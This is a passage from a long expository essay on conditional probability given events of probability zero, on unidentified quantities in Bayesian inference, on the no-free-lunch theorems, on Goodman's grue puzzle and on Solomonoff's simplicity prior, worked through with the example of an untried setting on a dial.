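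To see why, let r be the ratio of the probability of "heads every day before today" to that of "heads every day after today", given that at least one of them is true. Let h be the probability of heads today given the first event, and k the probability of heads today given the second. Extending the second event to include heads today changes the ratio to r/k. Extending the first event instead changes it to h × r. Both ratios compare heads on every day before some date with heads on every day from that date onwards, so they should be equal. Then h × k = 1, and since neither h nor k can exceed 1, both must equal 1. Dorr accepts this result and gives up independence. Myrvold prefers to keep both symmetries by leaving the conditional probabilities undefined.

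Mathematicians have proposed general rules for choosing among the possible answers. Bungert and Wacker (2020), in *The lion in the attic*, define a standard choice using Hausdorff measure, which extends length and area to more irregular sets. This choice depends on the distances between outcomes, which change if the outcomes are replaced by their square roots. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) uses the maximum entropy principle, which favours the least committal distribution. It attributes the ambiguity to the fact that measure theory does not distinguish an event of probability zero from an impossible one. Such a rule may be reasonable, but it is an addition to the original probabilities.

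### Conditioning on a partition

Andrei Kolmogorov, whose axioms are the standard basis of probability theory, concluded that probability conditional on an isolated event of probability zero is "inadmissible". He instead conditioned on a partition, a set of alternatives of which exactly one is true. The circles through the poles form a partition if we ignore the poles. A conditional probability then assigns a number to each alternative. For any group of alternatives with positive probability, the average of these numbers, weighted by probability, must equal the ordinary conditional probability given the group.

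The circles that cross the equator between 0 and 10 degrees east cover 1/18 of the Earth's surface, counting the far side. Within that region, 70.7% of the area is nearer to the equator than to a pole, so the conditional probabilities for these circles must average 0.707. The same is true of every other group of circles, and the natural solution is to give every circle the value 0.707.

We can also divide the Earth into circles parallel to the Greenwich circle, just as lines of latitude are parallel to the equator. The natural solution now spreads probability evenly along each circle. The conditional probability is then 1/2 on the Greenwich circle and higher on the small circles around the points on the equator at 90 degrees east and west. The average over the whole Earth is still 0.707.

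Conditional probabilities given the Greenwich circle thus differ between the two partitions. Easwaran accepts this and treats conditional probability as depending on the event, the condition and the partition. The probability that the dart landed at 1/4, given that it landed at 1/4 or 3/4, also differs between two partitions that both include this pair. It is 1/2 in a partition that pairs positions near 1/4 with positions 0.5 higher, and 0.37 in one that pairs them with positions whose square roots are about 0.366 higher.

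In Easwaran's view, the partition represents what a person could have learned instead, and this matters even in simple problems. Two of three prisoners will be executed, and each is equally likely to be spared. Prisoner 3 asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard names prisoner 1. Prisoner 3's chance of survival is still 1/3. The guard would certainly name prisoner 1 if prisoner 2 were the survivor, and would do so half the time if prisoner 3 were. The first case has probability 1/3 and the second 1/6, so the second is a third of the total. Prisoner 3 might wrongly conclude that the chance has risen to 1/2, because only two candidates for survival remain. The guard's two possible answers form a partition, but "prisoner 1 will die" and "prisoner 2 will die" don't, because both can be true.

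A person who ignores the partition can also face a sure loss. Suppose someone insists on 1/2 for every circle through the poles. Before learning anything about the point's location, this person would pay 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the point is nearer to the equator than to a pole. A bookmaker sells the bet and then announces which circle the point is on. Whichever circle it is, the person now values the bet at 50 cents and will sell it back for 51, losing 19 cents. The general requirement, called conglomerability, is that an event's probability must lie within the range of its probabilities given the members of the partition. Easwaran argues that without it, people could know before an experiment that any result would support a hypothesis.

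In *Conditioning using conditional expectations*, Gyenis, Hofer-Szabó and Rédei also defend Kolmogorov's method and call the clash with intuition "alleged". Myrvold objects that the probability of A given B should depend on A and B, not on how we describe B. If someone picks a point on the sphere without first selecting a circle, nothing in the situation favours either partition. Experiments don't force a choice either, since real instruments can distinguish only finitely many readings. Easwaran answers this kind of argument by arguing that scientists consider hypotheses about whether a quantity exceeds any given fraction, and that together these hypotheses distinguish uncountably many exact values.

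They disagree less when the problem itself provides the partition. In an example that Myrvold adapts from Thomas Bayes, two balls land at random, one after the other, on a square table one unit wide. Given that the first landed at distance x from the left side, the chance that the second lands further left is x. The process makes this answer clear, although each exact distance has probability zero.

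Even after we choose a partition, the numbers are unique only "almost everywhere". As with the two versions at setting 4, we could give the Greenwich circle 3% without changing any average. Requiring continuity restores 0.707. Easwaran hopes that continuity, or perhaps computability, could select the right solution more generally, but knows of no requirement that works in every case.

### Conditions without any probability

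Hájek already answered this defence in his 2003 paper. He grants that Kolmogorov's method gives 1/2 for the dart and the equator, and even takes this as evidence that the intuitions were sound. That evidence is weak if another partition gives 0.37 for the dart. But his main objection concerns conditions that have no definite probability.

If Joe tosses a fair coin, the chance of heads is 1/2. We may have no probability for Joe tossing the coin, and Hájek sees no reason why we should need one. Kolmogorov's method does need one, because it calculates the conditional probability from the probability of the condition and the probability of the condition together with heads. Vague probabilities cause a similar problem. A person may have only a rough idea of how likely the Democrats are to win an election and still be sure that, if they win, an unrelated coin has a 50% chance of heads.

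Easwaran suggests representing a vague opinion by a set of precise probability functions. Each function assigns the Democrats a different probability of winning, but all of them assign heads a probability of 1/2 conditional on a Democratic win. Someone who has never considered an event has no probability for it, but also has no beliefs conditional on it. If people can't assign probabilities to their own free choices, those choices may be part of the background against which other probabilities are defined.

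Hájek had anticipated the use of a set of functions. The set is supposed to contain every function that fits the person's opinions, including opinions about conditional probabilities, so it can't explain what conditional probabilities are. Using the set for missing probabilities also misrepresents people who decline to assign a probability, since it treats their lack of an opinion as a vague opinion.

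The proposal about background fits the dial well, since the experimenter's choice of setting need not have a probability. This removes the division by zero at setting 4, but we must still measure or assume the chance of success there, as we must with a causal model.

Myrvold would say that nothing is missing from a theory that leaves such a value open. Two theories of a random process that differ only in what they predict after histories of probability zero agree on the probability of every possible event, so they are the same theory. That is reasonable as long as the process keeps running as the theory describes. The 80% learner and the 3% learner have the same theory of the experimenter's trials in this sense. Which learner a customer consulted matters only when the customer turns the dial to 4, which has probability zero under that theory.

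## Does a Bayesian learner escape the problem?

A Bayesian learner avoids the 0/0 at setting 4 only if its hypotheses cover what happens there. Some learners use a joint model, in which each hypothesis describes both how often each setting comes up and how often trials at that setting succeed. Others use a conditional model, in which each hypothesis gives the chance of success at every setting but not how the settings come about.

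If every hypothesis in a joint model gives setting 4 probability zero, the learner does too, whatever weights it puts on the hypotheses. Its prediction at that setting is therefore still undefined (0/0).

A learner with a conditional model never has to divide by the probability of setting 4. Each of its hypotheses includes a success rate at setting 4, and the learner averages those rates using its current weights. This average is defined before the first trial and after any number of trials.

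*Deconstructing Bayesian Inference* draws a similar contrast for an agent that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s. The agent's predictions form a tree, with one prediction for each possible history. Suppose the tree predicts 0, 1, 0 and 1 with certainty, but the sequence is 0, 1, 0, 0. The tree still contains a prediction for the fifth digit. If the agent had only a probability for each sequence, the history 0100 would have probability zero, and the formula for the fifth digit's probability would give 0/0. A conditional model resembles the tree. The essay adds that a Bayesian agent "chooses its predictions for all eventualities beforehand" and can fill in the tree however it likes. Observations only determine which branch the agent follows.

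### When setting 4 is possible but unlikely

A joint model can also fall between these two cases by giving setting 4 a small chance of coming up. Suppose it has two hypotheses. Under hypothesis A, which has prior probability 0.999, the process that selects the settings never selects 4. Under hypothesis B, which has prior probability 0.001, the process selects 4 in 1% of trials, and those trials succeed with probability 0.9. The probability that the first trial is at setting 4 is 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.00001. The probability that it is at setting 4 and succeeds is 0.00001 × 0.9, or 0.000009. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the probability of success given setting 4, which is 0.9.

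If the process selects setting 4, A must be false, so B gets all the weight. B's prior weight cancels out of the calculation, so the prediction would be 0.9 even if that weight had been one in a billion. After 300 trials without setting 4, B's weight is down to about 1 in 20,000, and the prediction is still 0.9. The prediction becomes 0/0 only when B's weight is exactly zero. Any positive weight on B therefore gives the learner a defined prediction, but its value is the one B already contained.

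We now add a hypothesis C, with the same prior weight as B, on which setting 4 comes up in 0.1% of trials and succeeds 30% of the time. If the first trial is at setting 4, B is ten times as likely as C, and the prediction is about 85%. If setting 4 first comes up after 300 trials at other settings, the prediction is 54%, because its long absence counts against B more than against C. After 1,000 such trials, the prediction is 30%. The prediction changes even though the learner has seen no outcomes at setting 4, because the trials give information about how often setting 4 comes up, and the prior ties that frequency to the success rate.

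All of this assumes that the process selected setting 4. If a customer turns the dial to 4 by hand, that is no evidence against A, because A concerns how the experimenter's process selects settings. The learner then needs to know what would happen at setting 4 if A were true. If A leaves this open, the hypothesis that holds 99.9% of the learner's belief gives no prediction for the customer. If A instead implies that setting 4 would succeed 20% of the time, the learner should predict a success rate of 0.999 × 20% + 0.001 × 90%, or about 20%, for the customer, compared with 90% if the process had selected setting 4.

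Being asked about setting 4 is also no evidence for B if the person would have asked anyway. A conditional model builds in this assumption. Slavutsky and Blei (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* that the classical Bayesian treatment takes inputs as fixed, so a new input leaves the posterior unchanged. They think it should sometimes change. If an input hardly varied in training, the data can't show how much it matters, so a new case with a very different value should make the learner less certain.

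Slavutsky and Blei's remedy is a prior that depends on the new input. When the outcome is either success or failure, their formula multiplies each hypothesis's weight by p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success that the hypothesis assigns to the new input. Take two equally weighted hypotheses that agree about settings 1 to 3 but put the success rate at setting 4 at 80% and 60%. The factors are 0.16 and 0.24, so the weights become 40% and 60%, and the prediction falls from 70% to 68%. A hypothesis on which setting 4 always fails would lose all its weight. In tests on synthetic and real data, their method gave better uncertainty estimates under covariate shift than existing methods. At setting 4, though, the formula itself pulls the prediction towards 50%, and it would do the same if the machine jammed there.

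### The part of the prior that data can't revise

For a conditional model, we can work out exactly how much the trials at settings 1 to 3 contribute to the prediction at setting 4. Let S be the success rates at settings 1 to 3 and T the success rate at setting 4. Once we know S, the probability of the 300 outcomes is the same whatever T is, so p(data|S,T) = p(data|S). Bayes' rule, with S held fixed, gives

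p(T|S,data) = p(T|S) × p(data|S,T) / p(data|S) = p(T|S).

The learner doesn't know S exactly, so its actual belief about T is an average:

p(T|data) = average of p(T|S), weighted by p(S|data).

The data change the weights in this average, but they never change p(T|S), the prior distribution for setting 4 given the rates at the other three. Koop, Pesaran and Smith (2011), in *On Identification of Bayesian DSGE Models*, state this result for models of a whole economy and credit it to the econometrician Dale Poirier. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, state more generally that, given the identified part of a model, the data provide no information about the rest.

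As trials at settings 1 to 3 accumulate, p(S|data) concentrates on the true rates, and the learner's belief about T approaches p(T|S) at those rates. But if the prior spreads belief over a continuum of rates, rates of exactly 20%, 40% and 60% have probability zero, so p(T|S) is not uniquely defined there. This doesn't affect the learner's belief after any finite number of trials, and if p(T|S) varies continuously with S, the limit is unambiguous too.

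The prior must also allow the true rates. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* gives an example where it doesn't. A learner tosses a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, a 30% and a 60% chance of heads. It becomes more and more certain of 60%. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds of 60% over 30% have risen by a factor of about 800. A learner that makes this kind of mistake about S will carry it over to T if its prior links the two.

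Under the simplest prior, the four success rates are independent and belief about each is spread evenly from 0% to 100%. After the experimenter's 300 trials, a learner with this prior expects success rates of about 21%, 40% and 60% at the first three settings. At setting 4 its belief is still spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so it still expects 50%. A million more trials at settings 1 to 3, or completely different results there, would not have changed this.

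Most people would expect the other settings to have some relevance. Suppose a learner thinks the machine is equally likely to be flat, with a 40% success rate at every setting, or rising, with rates of 20%, 40% and 60% at the first three. If the machine is rising, the learner gives a 75% chance to a success rate of 80% at setting 4 and a 25% chance to a jam, with no successes. Its prediction at setting 4 starts at 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 50%. The 300 trials favour the rising machine by about 31 million to one, so the prediction moves to 60%. It stays there however many more trials are run at settings 1 to 3, because they can't distinguish a rising machine that jams at setting 4 from one that doesn't.

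A second learner differs only in thinking that a rising machine has a 25% chance of reaching 80% and a 75% chance of jamming. Its prediction for setting 4 starts at 30% and ends at 20%. The two learners agree about settings 1 to 3 at every stage, but their predictions for setting 4 differ by 20 percentage points before they see the data and by 40 points afterwards.

### How the problem can go unnoticed

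Koop and colleagues say that learning about an identified quantity can "spill over" onto an unidentified one. This worries them because economists often compare the prior with the posterior to check whether the data were informative. The first learner would pass that check at setting 4, since its prediction moved from 50% to 60%.

Spillover can occur even if the learner tries to make its beliefs independent, because limits on the possible values can make them dependent. Suppose a learner is sure that setting 4 does at least as well as setting 3 and spreads its belief evenly over all combinations of rates that satisfy this. It expects a success rate of 67% at setting 4 before the trials and about 80% afterwards, because the trials at setting 3 have made rates much below 60% implausible. Something similar happens in one of the economic models that Koop and colleagues examine. The discount factor,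 which measures how much people value the future, has no effect on the probability of the data. But the model's equations have a unique stable solution only for some combinations of the discount factor and the other parameters, so learning about the other parameters can shift beliefs about the discount factor.

They propose two better checks. The first compares the posterior for T with the average of p(T|S) over the posterior for S. The two are equal if T is unidentified and S is identified. The second simulates larger and larger data sets and tracks the precision of the posterior (one over its variance), which grows in proportion to the number of trials for an identified quantity and more slowly for an unidentified one. At setting 4 the precision would level off.

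*Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) states in its abstract that a Bayesian analysis is always possible with a proper prior, one whose probabilities add up to 1, but that there is "no Bayesian free lunch" because for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. For the learner who expects 80%, one such quantity is the fraction of the gap between the rate at setting 3 and 100% that the rate at setting 4 covers. The learner's belief about this fraction was spread evenly from 0 to 1 before it saw the data, and it remains so afterwards, so the prediction of 80% is just the halfway point between 60% and 100%.

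Poirier also warns that improper priors, whose total is infinite, can produce improper posteriors. For a success rate q, one improper prior has a density proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)). With this prior, the prediction equals the number of successes divided by the number of trials, which gives 20%, 40% and 60% at the first three settings. Setting 4 has no trials, so the posterior is still improper and the formula gives 0/0. This Bayesian therefore has no prediction there, and neither does the frequentist.

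A prior would remove the problem altogether if it fixed T completely once S is known. For example, a learner who is certain that the rates lie on a straight line will, in the limit, be certain that the rate at setting 4 is 80%. Florens and Simoni call this kind of identification "completely artificial" in models with finitely many parameters, because it requires a prior that was already certain. They find a less artificial version in some models with infinitely many parameters. Suppose a machine has an endless row of settings whose success rates are independent draws from one unknown distribution. After trying enough settings, a learner could discover that half of the rates are near 40% and half near 70%, and would then expect a rate of about 55% at an untried setting. Learners with different priors about that distribution would come to agree. But they would all have assumed that the untried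 setting's rate is drawn from the same distribution as the others, which may well be false for a setting the experimenter deliberately avoided.

### Merging of opinions

Bayesians often answer worries about conflicting priors with theorems on the merging of opinions. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best known of these in 1962. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes the theorem in terms of two agents with different priors who watch the same sequence and update their beliefs after each observation. If they agree in advance about which events are possible, their opinions about the future of the sequence will converge.

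In QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, the agents' probabilities become close for every event in the entire future at once, and both agents are certain beforehand that this will happen. Even convergence this strong need not settle the dispute at setting 4.

It doesn't, because the theorem is about what the agents will observe. Our two learners can agree completely about the experiment's future, since both are certain that it will never include setting 4 and both expect the same results at the other settings. Their predictions of 60% and 20% are about what would happen if someone turned the dial to 4, which never happens in the experiment.

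Now suppose setting 4 might come up one day. If both learners give it a 1% chance on every trial, an endless experiment will include infinitely many trials at setting 4, and their predictions there will converge. But their opinions can also merge while their predictions at setting 4 stay apart. Suppose both think the chance of setting 4 on trial n is 1/n². After 300 trials without it, the chance that it will ever come up is about 0.3%. The learners' probabilities for any future event can't differ by more than that, and the limit keeps shrinking as the experiment goes on. Yet if setting 4 came up on the next trial, one learner would still give success a probability of 60% and the other 20%. Their opinions have merged in the theorem's sense because setting 4 has become so unlikely to come up.

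According to Miller and Sanchirico, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used the theorem to conclude that players in a repeated game will eventually agree about the future course of play. The players can still disagree forever about how an opponent would respond to a move that nobody makes.

### Where Bayesian and frequentist ranges part company

When a quantity is identified, Bayesian and frequentist ranges usually become almost the same in large samples, and the prior hardly matters. At setting 4, the ranges can still differ even in large samples.

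Suppose setting 4 does at least as well as setting 3, and a million trials at setting 3 gave 60% successes. The identified set, meaning the values of T compatible with perfect knowledge of S, runs from 60% to 100%. According to Kline and Tamer (2016), such a set contains all the information the data provide about the quantity. A frequentist 95% confidence interval covers the whole set plus a small margin for sampling error at the lower end, so it runs from about 59.9% to 100%. A Bayesian who spreads belief evenly over the allowed combinations of S and T cuts 2.5% of the probability from each end and reports 61% to 99%.

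*Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) proves a general version of this. In large samples, the shortest Bayesian ranges leave out parts of the estimated identified set, while frequentist ranges extend beyond its boundaries. In the dial example, a machine whose success rate climbs to 60% and stays there satisfies the assumption and fits all the data, but the Bayesian range excludes it in practically every repetition of the experiment. The frequentist range includes it about 95% of the time.

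Gustafson (2011), in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*, shows that the Bayesian range is still a 95% range when averaged over the learner's prior. If the world produced many machines in the proportions given by that prior, the range would contain the true value for 95% of them. For any one machine, however, the share of repetitions in which the range contains the true value generally approaches either 0% or 100% as the sample grows. It approaches 100% if the true rate at setting 4 is 80%, and 0% if it is 60%.

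A prior's accuracy about settings 1 to 3 is no reason to trust it more at setting 4. Gustafson proved that, when machines are drawn from the prior, the limiting range misses the true value for 5% of those with any given value of an identified quantity. The failure rate is therefore the same whether the prior gave a machine's observed behaviour a high or low probability.

In a companion paper, *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, Gustafson (2011) asks whether a Bayesian gains anything by treating some values in the identified set as more plausible than others. One example is a drug trial in which some patients ignore their assignment. Never-takers refuse the drug even when assigned it, and always-takers take it even when not assigned it. The trial therefore contains no never-takers who took the drug and no always-takers who went without. If these two groups make up 40% of the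 population, even unlimited data would narrow the drug's average effect across the population only to a range 40 percentage points wide. In one of the paper's cases, that range is 30 to 70 points.

With uniform, independent priors on the unknown recovery rates, the Bayesian's distribution for the effect is higher in the middle of this range than at the ends. The effect reaches an end of the range only if both unknown rates are extreme in opposite directions, which the prior makes unlikely. The peak is sharper when the two groups are closer in size, because neither rate dominates the effect. The data also affect the shape, because they show how large each group is.

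To measure the benefit, Gustafson drew 10,000 sets of true values from the prior. The Bayesian density at the true effect was typically about 12% higher than that of a distribution spread evenly over the identified set. Most of this gain came from using the prior, and only about 2% came from information in the data beyond the location of the set. Gustafson acknowledges that using a prior helps a lot when the method is judged by averaging over that same prior. If the recovery rates of never-takers are not like draws from an even distribution, the Bayesian density could peak in the wrong place.

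### Is a coherent answer enough?

Many Bayesians have seen no problem in any of this. San Martín and González (2010) collect their remarks in *Bayesian identifiability*. Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". Eberly and Carlin argued in 2000 that a proper prior always leads to a proper posterior, and that every parameter can therefore be "well estimated".

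A subjectivist can defend Lindley's remark by arguing that probabilities are degrees of belief, meant to guide the holder's decisions. Suppose a customer would gain $3 from a success at setting 4 and lose $2 from a failure. Using the setting is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 40%. A customer who shares the first learner's beliefs expects to gain $1 per trial and should use it, while one who shares the second learner's beliefs expects to lose $1 and should not. Both have a definite answer that fits with everything else they believe. The experiment never tried setting 4, so any answer has to draw on something besides the data, and a prior at least makes that explicit.

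This is a good reply to the complaint that the prediction is undefined, but a weak one to the complaint that it is underspecified. The two customers have the same data and make opposite decisions. One of them is wrong about this machine, and no further trial at settings 1 to 3 could show which. Koop and colleagues similarly point out that when two economic models fit the data equally well but have different implications, a supporter of one cannot use the data to persuade a supporter of the other. Eberly and Carlin's phrase "well estimated" also goes too far. The learner with independent, even priors has a proper posterior at setting 4, but its estimate of 50% is badly wrong if the machine jams.

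San Martín and González show that all learning in a Bayesian model is concentrated on the identified part. They quote Joseph Kadane's view that identification is a property of the likelihood (the probability of the data under each hypothesis) and is the same for Bayesians and everyone else. So a Bayesian can't dismiss the problem as one that only frequentists have.

The problem is also easier for a Bayesian to overlook, because the analysis returns a smooth posterior for every quantity, whether or not the data were informative about it. Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the estimated identified set and information about the conditional prior, p(T|S), alongside the Bayesian range. A learner who trusts that setting 4 does at least as well as setting 3 would then report a range of 60% to 100% and explain that the estimate of 80% comes from spreading belief evenly across it. A customer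 who suspects that the success rate has levelled off could keep the range and ignore the 80%.

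## Which prior could supply the missing outcome?

The two customers disagree about setting 4 because they have different priors. A prior that everyone ought to share would help, and an obvious candidate is one that represents complete ignorance.

To simplify the counting, suppose each of the dial's four settings now either always succeeds ("yes") or always fails ("no"). There are then 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. The experimenter tries settings 1 to 3 and gets yes each time. Only two rules fit these results, "always yes" and "yes except at setting 4". A learner that began by giving all 16 rules the same probability must now give these two 1/2 each, so its probability of yes at setting 4 is still 1/2, as it was before the first trial.

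Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count the rules that fit a set of observations. With n inputs and k possible outcomes, k^(n−m) rules fit m observations, and at any unobserved input exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give each possible outcome. In their example, with 19 inputs and 19 outcomes, the learner observes that input 4 gives 4, input 8 gives 8 and input 11 gives 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible outcomes at input 0. Most people would guess 0, but the uniform prior gives 0 a probability of only 1/19.

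A frequentist who refuses to make assumptions does no better. They could randomly pick a rule that fits the data, test it on fresh inputs, and try another if it fails. A rule that passes is right about the tested inputs, but its predictions for unobserved inputs are still random.

### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert used this kind of counting to compare learning methods. His no-free-lunch theorems concern off-training-set error, a learner's error at inputs absent from its training data. If we average over all possible rules with equal weight, every learner has the same off-training-set error. At setting 4, a learner that predicts yes is right under one of the two remaining rules and wrong under the other, and so is a learner that predicts no.

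Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of someone who predicts each morning, for three days, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories and 128 methods of predicting each day from the days before. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Across the eight histories, a method that predicts a run of tasty days will continue therefore has the same record as one that predicts it will end.

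Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the equality need not hold if we score predictions by something other than a count of errors. With the logarithmic loss from earlier, a learner that predicts 50% at setting 4 has an average loss of 0.69 over the two remaining rules. One that predicts 90% for either outcome has an average loss of 1.20, so the uniform prior favours learners that don't lean towards either outcome.

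Cross-validation is the standard practice of setting some data aside and choosing whichever method predicts them best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, concludes that choosing the method that predicts the set-aside data worst would work equally well, averaged over all possible rules and counting only inputs outside the training data.

Wolpert does not recommend believing in a uniform prior. The theorems are meant to show that a method's success depends on how well it matches the world. At setting 4, the chance that a learner is right equals

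P(yes rule) × P(learner predicts yes) + P(no rule) × P(learner predicts no).

The first factor in each product describes the world and the second describes the learner. Wolpert's general formula is a sum of this kind over all possible rules. If a learner always predicts yes here, its probability of being right equals the probability that "always yes" is the true rule, and the learner's design cannot raise that probability.

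Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the mathematics but reject the slogan that all learning methods are equivalent, because nobody has justified the equal weights. They cite Rao and colleagues, who pointed out in 1995 that learning is impossible by definition if every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker result that needs no weights. Any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. This result already applies at setting 4, where some possible machines jam and others don't, so a learner that predicts either yes or no will be wrong about some of them.

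### How ignorant is the uniform prior?

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who tried to build a logic of induction, used the term "state description" for a complete account of which things have which properties. Our 16 rules are therefore 16 state descriptions, and the uniform prior gives them equal weight. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Carnap observed in 1950 that this equal weighting amounts to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future".

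The uniform prior also implies very strong beliefs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald credit Gerhard Schurz with observing that, for an endless sequence of outcomes, it gives probability 1 to two claims: that the share of yeses settles at exactly one half, and that no computer program could generate the sequence. Someone who knew nothing about a machine would hardly be certain of either.

Carnap preferred to give equal weight to each possible number of yeses and then divide that weight equally among the arrangements with that number. On the dial, the numbers 0 to 4 get 1/5 each. Four yeses can occur in only one way, so "always yes" gets the full 1/5. Three yeses can occur in four ways, so "yes except at setting 4" gets 1/20. After yeses at the first three settings, the probability of yes at setting 4 is therefore 4/5. Both priors are uniform over something, so we can't choose between them on the basis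 of ignorance alone. Carnap's 4/5 also depends on treating the settings as interchangeable, which is risky if the experimenter avoided setting 4 for a reason.

Experience with other machines can justify our prior for a new one only if we already think machines tend to resemble each other. Suppose we have tested 100 machines at all four settings and they always succeeded, and machine 101 has succeeded at the first three. Whatever the first 100 did, there are 16 possible rules for machine 101, and two of them still fit, one with success at setting 4 and one with failure. A prior that is uniform over all possible series of 101 machines therefore still gives success at setting 4 a probability of 1/2. Ebtekar and colleagues prove the general version and conclude that past experience can't be the ultimate justification for a prior.

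Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, shows that pessimistic results don't require weights. Belot's learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, predicts each digit before it appears, and succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. Any method succeeds on at most a countable set of sequences, meaning one that could be put in a numbered list, and fails on an uncountable set. Once a method has stopped making mistakes, its predictions determine every later digit, so a finite opening string fixes the whole sequence. Because all finite strings fit in a numbered list, so do the sequences on which the method succeeds. The set of all infinite sequences is uncountable, so uncountably many remain on which it fails. Each method also has an "evil twin" that succeeds on none of the same sequences, which could be the method that always predicts the opposite digit.

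A more lenient standard allows a method to keep making mistakes as long as its error rate approaches zero. The set of sequences on which the method succeeds is then uncountable but still meagre. Belot explains this with a game in which two players take turns adding digits to a growing string. A set of sequences is meagre if the second player can always force the resulting sequence outside it. Here the second player can do so by adding, on every turn, enough digits that the method gets wrong to bring its error rate up to one half.

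Belot's learners see each digit after predicting it, but a learner that predicts the outcome at setting 4 won't find out whether it was right unless somebody turns the dial to 4.

### Simple rules and strange words

Most people would predict yes at setting 4 because "always yes" is the simpler rule. We can turn this preference into a prior by measuring each rule's description in bits and halving the rule's weight for every extra bit. Suppose "always yes" takes 2 bits and "yes except at setting 4" takes 5. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32, a ratio of 8 to 1. Both rules fit the three yeses, so the ratio stays the same and the learner predicts yes at setting 4 with probability 8/9.

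Now suppose we call an outcome "yo" if it is a yes at settings 1 to 3 or a no at setting 4, and "nes" otherwise. The experimenter has seen yo, yo and yo. The rule we called "yes except at setting 4" is now "always yo" and takes 2 bits, while "always yes" is now "yo except at setting 4" and takes 5. The same procedure now gives yes at setting 4 a probability of 1/9.

Whether a word's definition mentions the setting depends on the language it is defined in. Our definitions of "yo" and "nes" mention it, which makes the words seem contrived. But someone who grew up with "yo" and "nes" could object to our words for the same reason, because they would define "yes" as "yo at settings 1 to 3 and nes at setting 4".

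Nelson Goodman published the original version of this puzzle in 1955, and Corfield explains it in *Projection and Projectability*. An object is "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain time t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald observed before t is both green and grue, so the same observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". These two hypotheses disagree about emeralds first observed later. The word "grue" connects an object's colour to when it is first observed, and Corfield warns against taking it to mean that emeralds change colour.

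The problem also arises without contrived colour words. The textbook section *Limitations* describes the same eight cases in two ways. One uses three yes-or-no features x, y and z. The other uses a, b and c, where a is true if an odd number of x, y and z are true, b is true if exactly one of x and y is, and c is true if exactly one of y and z is. The rule "an odd number of x, y and z are true" needs a large decision tree in the first description but is just "a" in the second. Conversely, "an odd number of a, b and c are true" is just "y" in the first description. *Limitations* argues that this need not worry us too much, since languages have evolved to be useful.

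Goodman's own answer was similar. We trust "green" because it is entrenched, meaning people have used it successfully in many past predictions. Corfield thinks more is involved than vocabulary. If an "emeraphire" is an emerald when first observed before t and a sapphire otherwise, then "all emeraphires are grue" is true, even though it uses two invented words. We reject "all emeralds are grue" because we know some mineralogy and optics, and can't imagine how the date of the first observation could affect a stone's colour. We do know that the colour of leaves depends on the date, so a summer of green leaves doesn't lead us to expect green ones in November.

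Corfield links this puzzle to dataset shift, also called distribution shift. If the time of observation is one of the inputs, every prediction about tomorrow concerns an input outside the support. We rarely notice this because we leave time out of the inputs and so treat tomorrow's emerald like any other. Corfield calls moving to a smaller set of variables "projection", a word philosophers also use for extending a regularity to new cases.

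Leaving out a variable can therefore merge an unobserved input with observed ones. The original experiment had 120 successes in 300 trials, so a learner that ignored the dial would predict 40% at setting 4. Ignoring the dial is a poor idea, because the success rate clearly depended on the setting. For this reason, Corfield requires the outcome distribution to be roughly the same across the inputs that a projection merges. We can check that for settings 1 to 3, but not for setting 4.

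Background knowledge has to supply what the data leave open. Suppose the top-left pixel is dark in 80% of the training images of handwritten digits but in only 20% of the new ones. We would ignore the difference because we know a corner pixel has little to do with which digit someone wrote. Corfield says we would be much less confident if we were given the same numbers with meaningless labels.

### A prior over all programs

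In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to work for every problem. It covers all the computer programs that could generate the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, quotes advocates who believe it may solve the problem of induction.

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, much as the length of a rule depends on the vocabulary. But any universal machine can imitate any other using a translator program. If the translator is c bits long, changing machines adds at most c bits to any program. This limit, called the "additive constant", is the same however long or complicated the data are.

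For long sequences, such constants hardly matter. Sterkenburg proves a bound for a learner that averages the predictions of many rules, giving rule i a starting weight of w(i). The learner assigns the data at least w(i) times the probability that rule i assigns them, so its total loss in bits can exceed that of rule i by at most −log₂ w(i). A rule with a starting weight of 1/32 therefore has an advantage of at most 5 bits, regardless of the number of predictions.

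The constant can determine the prediction at setting 4. A learner that uses the yo language and considers only our two rules gives "always yes" a starting weight of 1/9, so the bound allows an extra loss of log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Both rules predict yes at the first three settings, so the learner loses nothing there. If setting 4 is a yes, it loses all 3.2 bits on that prediction. The theorem still holds, because it allows the learner to give the true outcome a probability of 1/9. Changing each rule's length by three bits moved the probability of yes from 8/9 to 1/9.

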